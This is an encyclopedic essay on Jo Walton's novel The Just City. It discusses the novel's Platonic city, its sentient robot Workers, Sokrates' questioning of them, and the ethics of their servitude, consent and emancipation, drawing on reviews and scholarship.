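# Jo Walton's The Just City and its robot Workers

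## The novel, its city and its Workers

*The Just City* is a 2015 novel by Jo Walton, a Welsh writer of fantasy and science fiction who lives in Montreal. In it, the Greek goddess Athene gathers admirers of Plato from across history and helps them build the ideal city of his *Republic* on an island in the Bronze Age Aegean. Robots from the future do the manual work. The inhabitants call them Workers and treat them as tools until Sokrates, whom Athene has also brought to the island, starts asking them questions. In *Gods, Philosophers, and Robots*, an essay for her publisher's newsletter, Walton (2015) listed the novel's ingredients as classicists and philosophers, some Greek gods, ten thousand ten-year-olds from the slave markets of antiquity and "some construction robots from our near future".

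Tor Books published the novel in the United States on January 13, 2015. The edition has 368 pages, according to Tor Publishing Group's *The Just City* page. The British ebook followed at the end of February and the printed edition in July, according to *On sale today* by the book's editor, Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2015). The novel is the first volume of the *Thessaly* trilogy. The second, *The Philosopher Kings*, came out in June 2015, and the third, *Necessity*, on July 12, 2016, according to Apple Books' *Necessity* listing.

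### What Walton takes from Plato

Plato wrote the *Republic* around 375 BC as a conversation in which Socrates and his companions try to define justice. Socrates suggests looking for it first in a city, where it should be easier to see than in a single soul, so they design one. Its citizens fall into three classes: rulers, the soldiers who assist them, and the farmers and craftsmen who produce what everyone needs. The city is just when each class does its own work and leaves the others to theirs. A person is just when reason, spirit and appetite do the same.

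To get people to accept their places, Socrates proposes what translators call the noble lie. The rulers are to teach everyone that a god mixed metal into their souls at birth: gold for those fit to rule, silver for the soldiers, and bronze or iron for the producers. The rulers must be philosophers, since only philosophers know what is good. Women with the right abilities receive the same education as men and do the same jobs, including ruling. Rulers and soldiers own no property and have no families. They mate at festivals, paired by a lottery that the rulers secretly rig in favour of the best, and their children grow up without knowing who their parents are. To start such a city, Socrates suggests that the founders keep only the children aged ten and under and send everyone older away.

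Walton's founders try to carry out nearly all of this. They sort the children into gold, silver, bronze and iron, pair them off at festivals of Hera and separate babies from their mothers. Stoddard (2015), in a review also titled *The Just City*, observes that Plato wanted the elders to lie to the young about how the sorting took place, and that Walton explores how hard such a deception is to keep up. As one precaution, the founders keep the children from reading the *Republic* until they are fifty, the age at which Plato's philosophers take up government. Elsewhere the plan gives the founders too little detail to follow. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal (2024), in *Women philosophers and enslaved robots*, quote Kreusa, a former courtesan from first-century Corinth who now helps to run the city, complaining that Plato gives no guidance at all on how to tell an iron child from a bronze one.

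The novel departs most from Plato in its treatment of labour. Plato's producers, who grow the food and build the houses, are citizens, whereas in Walton's city the Workers do most of this work. The classicist Harloe (2019), in *Philosophers and kings*, therefore counts the novel's three classes as masters, children and Workers. These match Plato's classes only loosely, because the children are themselves divided into four metals, and because the masters expect to die out and leave the government to their best pupils. But Harloe does put the Workers in the third class, where Plato has the producers, although at the start of the novel nobody considers the Workers citizens of any kind.

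Scholars have long disputed whether Plato meant his city to have slaves. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal cite Gregory Vlastos, who argued that he accepted them, and Brian Calvert, who argued that a city so concerned with fairness would not have slaves. In the novel, Athene assumes that somebody has to do the work and looks for workers who are not slaves.

### Who lives there

The city stands on Kallisti, the island later known as Thera and today as Santorini, before the volcanic eruption that destroyed much of it. Athene chose the site because the gods in the novel can travel through time but cannot leave history visibly changed. She tells Apollo that her side of the island will fall into the sea and leave no trace. Apollo also sees a joke in the choice, since Thera is a candidate for the original Atlantis and the story of Atlantis comes from Plato.

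About 300 adults, called the masters, run the city. Each of them once prayed to Athene to live in Plato's Republic. They include Cicero, Plotinus and Boethius from the ancient world, Marsilio Ficino and Giovanni Pico della Mirandola from Renaissance Florence, and a number of women who barely appear in historical records. Many take new names on arrival. Pico becomes Ikaros, and Kylee, a woman from the twentieth century, becomes Klio. The masters plan in committees, and debate and vote in an assembly called the Chamber.

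Most of the male masters are old and most of the female masters are young. Athene could take a famous man only when he was close to death, because his earlier actions were part of history, but most of the women could vanish at twenty without anyone noticing. The masters share a dissatisfaction with their own centuries. In *Jo Walton Seminar*, an online symposium introduced by Farrell (2016), the ancient historian Neville Morley describes them as highly educated people who had found in Greece everything their own times lacked, whether their complaint was religious intolerance or the oppression of women.

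At first the masters and the robots were alone in the city. They spent five years planning and building it, according to *Jo Walton*, a reader's review by bibliogramma (2015). Then the masters fetched more than 10,000 children (Harloe's figure is 10,800), all about ten years old and able to speak Greek. Athene says they were orphans, slaves, abandoned children and volunteers. Many came from slave markets, which later troubles the city's founders.

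Three people tell the story in alternating chapters. The excerpt on Worlds Without End's *The Just City* page includes the start of two of their stories. Simmea was born Lucia, a farmer's daughter from a village near Alexandria. Pirates killed her father and brothers and shipped her to the market at Smyrna. She was eleven, but the slavers had told all the children to say ten because buyers wanted ten-year-olds. Ficino, a man in a red hat, asked her what seven times seven was, then seven times forty-nine, then whether she could read. He bought her and renamed her and the boy chained behind her Simmea and Kebes, after the two friends who argue with Socrates on the last day of his life in Plato's *Phaedo*. Simmea comes to love the city, but Kebes, whose real name is Matthias, promises never to forgive any master.

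Maia, the second narrator, is one of the masters. She was born Ethel Beecham in Yorkshire in 1841, and her father, a clergyman, taught her Greek and Latin alongside a brother who had no gift for either. When her father died, she lost the only person she could talk to about books. On a tour of Italy with an aunt, she bought some second-hand volumes of Plato and read the passage in the *Republic* on the education of women. A day later, in the Pantheon in Rome, she found herself praying to Athene to let her live in Plato's city and work to make it real, and she was transported there before she had time to be shocked at her prayer.

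The third is the god Apollo. The nymph Daphne turned into a tree to escape him, and he arranges to live one human life to understand why. He times his birth so that he will be ten when the masters come to buy children, and Athene arranges a famine so that his family will have to sell him, as the reader David Dyer-Bennet notes in DD-B (2017), *Book Note*. In the city he is a boy called Pytheas, who knows he is Apollo and hides it from the other children. Athene also secretly joins them as a child, as Paul Weimer mentions in Reactor's *Robots, Time Travel, and Social Experiments* (2016).

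A pupil, a founder and a god narrate this first book. None of the narrators is a Worker, and for a long time the reader sees the Workers much as the masters do, from the outside and in passing.

### The Workers

Athene chooses robots in the first chapter, during a conversation with Apollo about Daphne. She has been explaining to him that Daphne had a choice to make and that he never asked her. He sums up the lesson in two terms that recur throughout the book: "volition", a being's own will, and "equal significance", the principle that other people's lives and choices count as much as one's own. He thinks he might learn more about both as a mortal, as long as nobody sends him to a high-tech age that has forgotten him. Athene answers that she wants only robots from high-tech societies. Apollo is surprised. "Would you rather have slaves?" she asks. "Point," he says, and tells the reader that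 slavery has always made him and Athene deeply uneasy.

The two gods discuss the matter in four short lines before turning to Plato. Both assume that one uses robots to avoid wronging anybody. Neither asks whether these robots might have volition, although they were discussing that word a minute earlier. Harloe reads the robots the same way, as letting Athene and her philosophers pursue utopia without the "uncomfortable" institution.

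The Workers put up buildings, farm the land, prepare food, clean, and look after the gardens. Klio tells the other masters that all their comfort depends on the Workers, and that no human in the city could do some of the work. The machines run on electricity, which they draw from what the novel calls feeding stations. Sources differ on which century they come from. Walton writes in her essay that they come from "our near future", while the synopsis on Tor Publishing Group's page gives "the far human future". Walton is presumably the better guide, and Stoddard also dates them to the near future. Either way, they come from a later time than all the masters, so nobody in the city grew up with such machines.

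Workers understand and carry out spoken orders but cannot speak, so the masters can run the city for years by giving instructions without needing a reply. DD-B points out that nobody in the city understands the Workers well, including Athene, who brought them. The Workers also break down and wear out. Stoddard describes committees struggling to decide how to keep things going as this happens, which he takes as a hint of the troubles of any planned economy.

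The low standing of the city's technology committee helps explain why the masters did not look closely at the Workers. Apart from Ikaros, its members are nearly all young women, and Holbo (2016), in *Walton's Republic*, quotes Maia's account that the masters therefore came to see technology as "feminine and unimportant". Many of them already thought of the history of inventions as the dull part, "the bit where nothing happened". Masters from antiquity or the Renaissance had a further reason, because the Workers had come from a goddess. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal suggest that these masters regarded the Workers as magic, which reason could not examine. Weimer observes that most of the characters do not think of the Workers as robots.

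According to a review in The Register (2015), people in the city generally believed that the Workers had no mind or intellect. Few if any of them seem to have had grounds for this belief. The city was full of philosophers, but they had never treated the Workers as a subject for philosophy. Holbo, himself a philosopher, thinks it important to the book that the robots mean so little to anyone at first.

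### Walton's Sokrates

Walton told Liz Bourke (2015), in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that she came to Plato as a teenager through Mary Renault's historical novels, in which he and Socrates are characters. She began with the *Symposium* and read the dialogues much as she read science fiction, for ideas about how the world might be. At fifteen or sixteen, she said, she would have listed Heinlein, Le Guin, Delany and Plato as the people who had thought about what the world ought to be like. She found Plato right about many things and wrong about many others, often in the same passage, and wanted to argue with him.

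That led to the first novel-length work she finished, *Thessaly*, in which time travellers tried to found Plato's city and ran into trouble. Ficino was in it, although she knew only that he had translated Plato. She then left the idea alone for decades, took a degree in Classics and Ancient History at Lancaster, and went on reading for pleasure, until she suddenly saw how to do it properly. The Apollo of the finished book came from a Bernini statue she had seen in Rome in 2011. In a line from her website that Sumana Harihareswara quotes in the same symposium as Morley, she calls the idea of trying out the Republic "so obvious everyone should have had it".

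When choosing who would live in the city, Walton wanted Renaissance humanists at the centre because they had already tried to reinvent the ancient world, and she needed people who could plausibly have prayed to Athene. Ficino and Pico were suitable, but Petrarch was too devout a Christian and Machiavelli was too attached to Florence.

Sokrates was the hardest character to portray, since no writings of his own survive and his followers' portraits of him differ. Walton drew on Plato's portrait and the more practical figure in Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, and found the tension between them useful. She noticed that in the dialogues he could be annoying and perverse but was never cruel. She also noticed that he talked with everyone he met and sometimes stood in the rain thinking until someone fetched him in, and she gave her character that restlessness.

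Bourke thought the portrait generous, because Walton's Sokrates talks to women as equals and has little of the vanity that she finds in Plato's version. Walton agreed that she had idealised him. She argued that Plato had admitted two women, Axiothea and Lasthenia, to his school, and that she was free to decide he got his views on women from Socrates, since no evidence shows whether he did. Bourke was not wholly persuaded, and said that a man may accept the equality of exceptional women in theory and still be bad at it in practice. The trait that matters most to the plot is that Sokrates talks to everyone he can. Walton reasoned that such a man would have talked just as eagerly to women, "and robots", had there been any.

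Sokrates reaches the island in the city's fifth year. Athene and his old friend Krito took him out of Athens just before his execution, and the masters want him to teach rhetoric to the children, who are now old enough to learn it. Dyer-Bennet suspects that the masters delayed his arrival because they knew how disruptive he would be. Unlike the other masters, he had not asked in any way to come, as the novelist Jack Deighton remarks in *The Just City by Jo Walton*. He had been ready to die, and he complains that Krito overruled both his wishes and his daemon, the inner voice he trusted to warn him off mistakes. He remembers asking, "What would I do in Thessaly?" The question goes back to Plato's *Crito*, where he refuses Crito's offer of refuge in that part of Greece. He disowns the *Republic* as something Plato made up and attributed to him, warns his new pupils not to trust everything "that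 ass Plato wrote", and leaves to find other people to talk to.

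## How Sokrates finds that the Workers have minds

Sokrates takes an interest in the Workers soon after he arrives. People tell him that the Workers have no minds, but The Register's reviewer notes that he will not take this on trust. According to Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal, he is the first person in the city to consider seriously that the Workers might be more than clever tools. He suggests that they might have "self-will and desires" and be "very interesting to talk to".

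Sokrates' suspicion that the Workers have minds gives him a reason to investigate, but he has very little evidence at this stage. The Workers carry out complicated jobs and respond correctly to speech, but an engineer could have built a machine to do both without giving it any inner life.

### Questions to machines without voices

Sokrates investigates by going up to Workers and asking them questions. He does this for at least a year, according to a reader called Avram in *The Just City: Spoilers, Arguments, and Speculations*, a thread that Abi Sutherland (2015) opened on the blog *Making Light*. At first he gets no reply. He can't conclude anything from the silence, since a mindless machine and a thinking one without a voice would behave alike. He knows that the Workers obey spoken orders, so they must take in language somehow, but a machine that listens only for commands might ignore questions.

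Sokrates's questioning has a precedent in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry until the boy works out how to double the area of a square. Socrates concludes that the knowledge was in the boy's soul all along. Andrew M, another reader in the *Making Light* thread, remarks that Socrates says he is only asking questions there but fairly clearly guides the boy to the answer. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal call the method in the novel maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, because Plato's Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps others deliver their ideas. The risk is that the questioner may supply the idea himself. Walton's Sokrates runs less of this risk than Plato's, at least with the question that finally gets a reply, because he asks a Worker whether it likes its job, and the wording doesn't suggest an answer.

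### The bulbs

The Worker is planting bulbs, and it arranges them to spell "no". DD-B infers that the robots know English. The word is the same in Italian, the language of Ficino and Ikaros, but it is not Greek, the language the city's children speak.

It is hard to believe that the bulbs spelled a word by coincidence. People do see letters in clouds and stains, but this was a real word that answered Sokrates' question, and it came from the machine he had asked. A fault is no more likely, because a damaged robot might put bulbs in the wrong place but would not usually spell with them.

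A prank is a better explanation, and nothing about the flower bed itself rules it out. Workers do as people tell them, so a joker who had overheard Sokrates needed only to order the robot to plant in that pattern. The joker would also have needed to know a modern language, which limits the suspects to masters such as Klio, Maia and the Italians.

The reply might also have come from a program, since whoever designed a robot to understand orders could have given it a way to answer simple questions without feeling anything. The answer "no" also proves less than it seems to, because it would be just as correct for a wheelbarrow, which does not like anything. A "yes" would have been a stronger claim. The better evidence is that the Worker replied at all, and how it did so. As far as anyone knew, nobody had told it to write or given it anything to write with, and it saw that it could use the job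 in front of it to write a message.

That is evidence of intelligence, the ability to understand things and solve problems. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, and a sentient Worker might find a day of planting bulbs dull or unpleasant. Personhood is a status that requires others to take someone's will and interests into account. These three don't always occur together. A machine might solve problems without feeling anything, and a mouse can suffer although people don't regard it as a person.

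Kanta Dihal, a scholar of stories about intelligent machines, writes in *Enslaved Minds* (2020) that giving machines mental faculties raises ethical questions that giving them muscle power does not. The Workers can follow spoken instructions, which takes some sort of mental faculty. So the masters, who thought they had acquired only muscle power, had relied on the Workers' intelligence for years before anyone wondered about the Workers' feelings.

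### The question to Klio

Sokrates eventually asks Klio how the Workers receive their orders. Avram says in the *Making Light* thread that he nearly shouted "Finally!" on a bus when he read this, because such a clever man had taken fifteen chapters to ask "the most obvious question". By his count, Sokrates first shows interest in the Workers in chapter 10, starts questioning them in chapter 16 and asks Klio in chapter 25, ten months after the first festival of Hera.

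The complaint is fair, because the answer bears on the rival explanations of the bulbs. It would help to show who could have set up a prank, and it might show whether the designers gave Workers any way to reply. In Sokrates's defence, the delay is in character. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates recalls losing patience with natural science because an account of his bones and sinews would never explain why he chose to stay in prison. A man who thinks like that will ask a Worker for its reasons before he asks anyone about its parts. He also had no real expert to consult. Another reader in the thread, rea, points out that the city's main robot handler, Lysias, comes from our future but from an earlier time than the robots. Lysias can do a little programming but does not really understand the machines.

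Anyone who found such a message in a flower bed today would have a further reason for doubt. Chatbots learn from a lot of human writing, much of it by people complaining about their work, so a chatbot can write that it dislikes its job whether or not it dislikes anything. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose instead checking whether an AI has the features that neuroscientific theories would lead one to expect in a conscious system. Finding such features makes consciousness more likely but doesn't prove it. By this standard the bulbs are weak evidence, and Sokrates's question to Klio was a small step towards better evidence. The bulbs are still stronger evidence than a chatbot's complaint in one respect, because the Worker's job, unlike a chatbot's, didn't involve producing sentences. How much this matters depends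 on how the Worker learned the word. If its makers had trained it on human writing, it too might have been repeating what people say.

### Crocus

By the time Sokrates has his first full conversation with a Worker, he has an ally, Aristomache, whom Walton based on Ellen Francis Mason, a nineteenth-century translator of Plato. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal note that Mason published her translations anonymously to avoid prejudice against female scholars, and that most of the people who begin to see the Workers as persons are women. Aristomache joins Sokrates in studying the robots and helps him report the discovery to the Chamber, where Cicero replies that the Workers are natural slaves.

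Sokrates's conversation with the Worker that planted the bulbs rules out a prank. A joker could arrange one word in advance, but not a series of sensible replies to questions that Sokrates has yet to think of. The Worker could still be only following a program, because a sufficiently good program could also hold a conversation. Sokrates has to judge from the outside whether the Worker has a mind, as people do with one another.

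Walton confirms in a later book, *Necessity*, that the Workers have minds. In its opening chapter, Apollo tells Hermes that the robots "turned out to be sentient, only to start with nobody knew that". Alexandra Pierce mentions in her review for Strange Horizons that Crocus also narrates some chapters, so readers can follow a Worker's thoughts directly, while Sokrates had to infer that the Workers could think.

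During their talk, Sokrates names the Worker Crocus, after a flower that people plant as a bulb. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal, drawing on Dihal, write that names turn the Workers from mere objects into individuals. They call the robot in the flower bed "it", then switch to "he" in the next sentence, once it has a name. A name cannot give anything a mind, whether a Worker or a ship, but it lets the city pick out one Worker from the rest, remember what he said last week and ask him about it.

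Naming has a less comfortable history in this city, where the masters bought children and renamed them. Like the masters, Sokrates chooses the Worker's name himself, though it is warmer than the name of another Worker, who goes by Sixty-One.

The same two scholars compare the naming to the passage on lord and bondsman in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Hegel argued that nobody becomes fully self-conscious without being recognised by another self-conscious being. He imagined two such beings fighting for recognition until one gives in to save its life and becomes the other's bondsman. The lord's victory does not satisfy him, because he does not respect the only person who recognises him. The bondsman shapes things through his work and comes to see his own mind in them.

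That last part suits Crocus, who first makes himself known through a job he was ordered to do, but other parts suit him less well. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal take Hegel to mean that a being who attains self-consciousness cannot be enslaved, but Hegel's bondsman is self-conscious and serves anyway. Crocus also answered Sokrates before he had a name, so recognition did not produce that first reply. Hegel is also an awkward authority on who should be free. James and Knappik (2025) argue in *Hegel and Colonialism* that his account of lordship and bondage is deeply entangled with his disturbing views on slavery and race.

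### From awareness to a soul

Sokrates states his argument late in the book, after the Chamber has voted to free the Workers. "Those who are aware can choose the good, and therefore they have souls," he says, and he adds that he does not know whether their souls are of the same kind. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The Workers are aware.
2. Whoever is aware can choose the good.
3. Whoever can choose the good has a soul.

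It follows that the Workers have souls. The logic is sound, so any weakness must lie in the premises.

Sokrates's evidence that Crocus is aware is what Crocus has told him. If Crocus really dislikes planting bulbs, he must be aware of something, because nobody can dislike a thing without some experience of it or opinion about it. But Crocus could report a dislike without feeling it. Their conversation is stronger evidence than the bulbs were, and so is some Workers' wish to study as the children have. A machine that asks for lessons shows curiosity and some idea of its own future, which is harder to explain away than a single word.

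The second premise looks false if "aware" means only sentient. Newborn babies and most animals feel hunger and cold but cannot weigh right and wrong. The premise is more plausible if Sokrates means being aware enough to ask whether what you are doing is worthwhile. He may also be thinking of the view, which Plato gives him in the *Meno* and the *Protagoras*, that everyone pursues what they believe to be good. On that view, a Worker who would rather not plant bulbs already has a rough idea of something better, and philosophy can start from there. Being able to choose the good would then mean being able to learn what it is, which a baby can also do in time.

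The third premise depends largely on what a soul is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* explains that ordinary speakers of Classical Greek used the word for, roughly, whatever a living creature has and a corpse lacks. Campbell (2021) argues in *Self-Motion and Cognition* that Plato's soul also has to be both the source of motion and the thing that thinks, because it moves things by means of its thoughts, for instance by examining and deliberating. A Worker that only carried out orders might not qualify, since its movements would begin with someone else. But unless there was a prank, nobody had ordered the Worker to spell "no".

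So a Platonist could grant Crocus a soul without much trouble. But a soul alone would not make Crocus a person, since on Campbell's reading Plato thought that even plants had souls with a simple kind of cognition. In Sokrates's argument, the ability to choose the good is a stronger basis for the Workers' standing than the soul he infers from it, because a being who can choose has a will that others can respect or override.

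In this story, souls are also a matter of fact. The gods know that they pass from one life to another, and in *Necessity* Walton's Apollo says that souls grow and never decline, even as bodies fail. But Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal describe Apollo, some time after the bulbs, wondering whether the Workers are sentient. He is living as a mortal at the time, without his divine powers, so he has to guess whether they have souls. If they are sentient, he cannot see what the city gained by having them instead of slaves, and he supposes that Athene may have picked ones that are not.

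### When the minds began

Sokrates learns that Crocus has a mind, but not how long he has had one. A review on radio station WFDD's website describes robots that "develop sentience", which suggests that they arrived without it. Athene takes a similar view in her final debate with Sokrates, where, according to Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal, she insists that the Workers might never have developed souls if they had not come to the island.

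Crocus offers his own explanation in Walton's (2016) *A Dialogue With a Very Odd Bibliography*, a playful reply to essays on her books. He is raking sand in the exercise ground when Sokrates asks whether people benefit from doing many kinds of work. Looking back on his earliest memories, Crocus says that the diversity of his tasks was "part of what made me aware". He thinks his soul would never have woken if he had only raked sand, built sleeping houses or looked after goats. He limits the claim to his own experience, and he may not be the best witness to what caused the change, since he is recalling a time when he was barely conscious.

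In *Necessity*, Crocus offers a slightly different idea. According to Pierce's review for Strange Horizons, he was the first Worker to become sentient, and he wonders whether having to set priorities made the Workers conscious. The two suggestions fit together, since a robot with one job never has to decide what to do first. If he is right, the city made its Workers conscious by giving them more than one job, although Plato wanted everybody to keep to a single occupation. The masters may also have been correct about the machines in the first year but wrong by the sixth.

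## Servitude, consent and the freeing of the Workers

### Tools that work by themselves

Athene's idea of replacing slaves with machines has a precedent in the *Politics*, where Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work, on command or by anticipating what people want. His examples are the statues of Daedalus, which in legend could move, and the tripods of Hephaestus, which rolled into the gods' assembly on their own. He writes that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

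*Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, an article on the Stanford Humanities Center's website, considers whether Aristotle named an absurd condition to show that slavery could never end, or thought that people could one day build such tools. The article favours the second reading. It suggests that Athenians found robots believable because their slaves already showed them what a robot would be for.

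Aristotle counted slaves as tools, and he divided tools into those with souls and those without. A ship's steersman uses a rudder, which has no soul, and a lookout, who has one. The lookout is useful because he can notice a rock and judge whether it is dangerous, and a machine that replaced him would have to do the same. If the machine could do this without feeling or wanting anything, the steersman would wrong nobody by using it. If it had a will of its own, it would be another tool with a soul, and using it would raise the same problem as using a slave. So robots solve the problem of slavery only if they have no minds, and nobody in the city had checked whether the Workers had them.

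Aristotle also thought that slavery was just for some people. He claimed that natural slaves can follow other people's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, so they are better off under a master who can. The philosopher Dan Lowe, in *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, rejects every step of the argument. People who could not deliberate would need a guardian, not a lifetime of forced labour. Few people fit the description, and the slaves of Athens, who included bankers and accountants, generally did not. Where slaves did seem less able than citizens, Lowe blames slavery itself, which had denied them an education. Harloe finds that even Aristotle was uncomfortable with part of his case. Aristotle says that nature intends slaves and free people to have different bodies, then admits that the opposite often happens.

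In the Chamber, Cicero, whom the other characters call Tullius, applies this doctrine to the Workers. "And if there ever were natural slaves, the workers are clearly that," he says. Because of the "if", he doesn't have to defend the enslavement of any human being. The Workers fit the doctrine better than humans do in one respect, because somebody made them for labour. Crocus accepts this in Walton's *A Dialogue With a Very Odd Bibliography*, where he says that Workers are by nature "intended to work", but he adds that he is also a philosopher. But the makers' purpose shows only what the makers wanted. Aristotle's test was whether a being can deliberate, and the masters had some evidence that the Workers could. By the time Cicero speaks, the masters have already been taking out the part of the Workers that makes decisions.

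Vlastos and Calvert disagree about whether Plato's city had slaves, and this affects how one judges Athene's choice of robots. She was correcting a fault in the plan if Vlastos was right that it did, but if Calvert was right that it didn't, she gave the city an underclass that Plato had left out. Walton's Apollo agrees with Calvert in the dialogue, praising Plato for abolishing slavery and giving the work to the people best suited to it.

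### Work that nobody notices

Karl Marx quoted Aristotle's remark about tools in *Capital* (1867) and replied, very sarcastically, that machinery had proved to be the surest way to lengthen the working day. The economist Brad DeLong set the two passages beside Walton's novel in Equitable Growth's *Glosses on Jo Walton's Plato Fanfic and Robots* (2016). Aristotle overlooked that whoever owns the machines decides how to use the time they save. In Athene's city much of that time goes to philosophy, which gives the philosophers a reason not to examine the machines too closely.

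In *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal discusses the trilogy alongside two better-known stories. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", is about manufactured workers who rise up and kill nearly all of humanity. Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) follows artificial people who have escaped from forced labour in space. Walton's Workers rebel much more mildly, by refusing to work. Dihal compares all three stories to the history of slave revolts, and suggests that if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

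The comparison with slavery also fits the masters. Dihal argues, as Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal report, that the masters are torn between keeping their standard of living and admitting that the Workers are sentient. Admitting it would mean sharing the work among themselves and the children, which would leave everyone less time for philosophy. Dihal concludes that nobody can achieve Plato's project without slavery. The first novel is only a partial test of this claim, because the freed Workers agree to keep working, and Athene removes most of them before anyone can see whether the arrangement would last.

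Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal read the Workers as a symbol of the undervalued cleaning, cooking and caring that keep a society alive. Women have traditionally done most of this work, and the masters' low opinion of the technology committee supports the connection. So does a scene in which Maia, helping a young woman through labour, points out that the male masters are not there. When the next generation gives birth, she says, this woman will be organising which of the "iron girls" do the work and wipe up the blood. So even with the robots, women still do much of the city's drudgery, and the city plans to pass it on to women of lower rank.

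In *Original Sin* (2016), an essay for the same online symposium as Holbo's, Maria Farrell similarly argues that a city cannot be just if its rulers "pretend that food comes for free". The likeness between the women and the Workers is limited, however, because the female masters could at least compare grievances and vote in the Chamber, while the Workers could do neither.

### Daphne and the others

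Apollo chased Daphne because he enjoyed chasing nymphs, and he could not see why she prayed for help to Artemis, who turned her into a tree. Maria Farrell observes that he saw seduction and pursuit as points on a continuum, and did not think of consent as simply present or absent. But Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal point to a later passage where he reflects that he had deliberately forgotten that Daphne was unwilling.

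A person can overlook someone else's volition, or can recognize it but deny it equal significance with his own. Apollo made both mistakes with Daphne. For years most of the masters don't notice that the Workers have wills, and Cicero decides that those wills matter less than his own as soon as Sokrates and Aristomache tell him what they have found.

Other people on the island have complaints like Daphne's. Ikaros rapes Maia, although she has told him no and explained why, and later he seems to have put it out of his mind. Krito and Athene carried Sokrates off after he had refused rescue. The masters bought the children without giving them a choice and forbade them to leave. Athene brought the Workers to the island without asking them either.

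These wrongs differ in what the victims had been able to say. Daphne had run away, and Maia and Sokrates had refused in plain words, so their wishes were clear. The children were old enough to answer, but nobody asked them. The Workers could not speak, and if Crocus is right about how his mind began, they may at first have had no minds. In that case, the wrong to them began when they had developed minds and the masters kept giving them orders. The masters could say at first that they didn't know, but that excuse became much weaker once a Worker had spelled out its answer in flower bulbs.

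The motives also differed. Apollo and Ikaros wanted something for themselves, whereas Krito thought he was saving a friend and the masters believed they were giving the children a better life. In *Plato vs. Metaphysics, or How Very Hard it Is to Un-Learn Freud*, the historian and novelist Ada Palmer (2016) helps explain how kindly people could believe this. The masters came from societies with many kinds of unfreedom, and each judged the city against what they had known. Ficino was the son of the Medici family's doctor, and Cosimo de' Medici had him educated to translate Plato and teach Cosimo's grandchildren. It was a great opportunity, and he was in no position to turn it down. Palmer compares this with what happened to the children. When Ficino bought a clever girl in a slave market, he may have felt he was offering her the same chance.

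### Whether a good result excuses it

In the Last Debate, Athene suggests that the Workers may owe their souls to the island, which is also her defence for bringing them there. One can defend buying the children in the same way, since many of them would otherwise have spent their lives as slaves. Maia says it was all "for their own good".

Athene's defence has some force when applied to the Workers. If they had no minds when she fetched them, she overrode nobody's will, and Crocus's own account of how his mind began supports her. Her defence fails if they were sentient all along, which is how Neville Morley, commenting on Maria Farrell's essay, had read the story. Even if Athene is right about their origins, she has justified only bringing them to the city. Giving children life doesn't entitle parents to a lifetime of their unpaid labour. Athene also can't take much credit for giving the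 Workers life, because she had chosen robots to avoid having slaves.

The defence is weaker for the children. Simmea was living on her family's farm until the raiders came, and both Harloe and Maria Farrell point out that the masters' search for ten-year-olds may have encouraged the slavers. If the masters' money helped cause the kidnappings, they cannot fairly call the purchases rescues. Apollo recalls in the dialogue that Simmea used to say the masters should instead have collected the babies whom people in antiquity left outdoors to die. Babies cannot consent, but taking these would not have broken up families.

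Holbo asks the general question behind these defences, which is whether a lack of consent rules out a plan that is bound to turn out well. He asks whether it was rational for Daphne to become a tree when her suitor was a god and any son of theirs was sure to be a hero, and he thinks the case for building Plato's city depends on much the same question. Athene's lesson to Apollo implies that a lack of consent does rule out such a plan, since the choice would still have been Daphne's even if he could have promised her a happy life.

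The city was not certain to turn out well. Apollo says the interesting thing was to see how much of the plan could work "and how it was going to fail". Sokrates accuses Athene of meddling with people's lives for her own amusement, "in ignorance of whether the outcome is good or evil". Holbo quotes Nietzsche's remark that people who say they seek the truth often enjoy the hunt more, and asks how far Athene built the city for the same pleasure. If she did, she has treated thousands of people rather as Apollo treated Daphne. In the *Making Light* thread, the reader called rea considers it the central irony of the book that Apollo goes to Athene to learn about volition and she turns out not to understand it herself.

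### The strike and the vote

Soon after the episode of the bulbs, some of the Workers refuse to leave their feeding stations. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal describe this as a nonviolent uprising and a kind of strike, helped by Sokrates and some of the children. The stations are a sensible place to strike because the Workers can stay charged there without working.

The masters respond by replacing the part of each Worker that makes decisions. Pytheas says this amounts to "cutting out their minds". It would only be a repair if the Workers were mindless, but if a Worker has learned to refuse, the operation may destroy whoever was refusing and leave behind an obedient machine. Klio explains that the masters are so anxious to get the Workers moving because, although they have said for years that the city should depend less on the Workers, nobody has been willing to do anything about it.

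Aristomache eventually makes a passionate speech for the Workers in the Chamber, Sokrates calls for a vote, and the masters free them. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal give her speech much of the credit for the result. The Workers agree to go on working, and the masters accept that they will have to negotiate from now on. The discussion then turns to whether the Workers should become citizens, and the masters learn that some Workers want the education the children have had. Later the masters discuss how the humans might share the labour.

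It is hard to say how freely the Workers agreed. For consent to mean much, a person must be able to refuse without suffering something much worse. The Workers lived on an island and got their electricity from the city's feeding stations, so they could not easily have gone elsewhere. They also had reason to fear refusing, because when Workers had last refused, the masters replaced their decision-making parts.

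The Workers' makers may also have left them inclined to agree to what they are asked. Simmea's friend Klymene, who was born a slave, has a similar difficulty. She confesses to Maia that even in the city she still thinks like a slave, trying to please the masters when she is supposed to be pursuing excellence for herself. Nobody threatens her, but her old life still shapes what she wants. A robot designed to obey might find it at least as hard to tell its own wishes from its orders.

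The Workers did, however, have more bargaining power than most freed slaves. The masters could not run the city without them and knew it. Crocus had already shown that he could give an unwelcome answer. The request for education was the Workers' own idea, since educating them was no use to anyone who only wanted the fields ploughed. Their agreement looks like that of employees who need the job and have only one possible employer, but can still ask for better terms.

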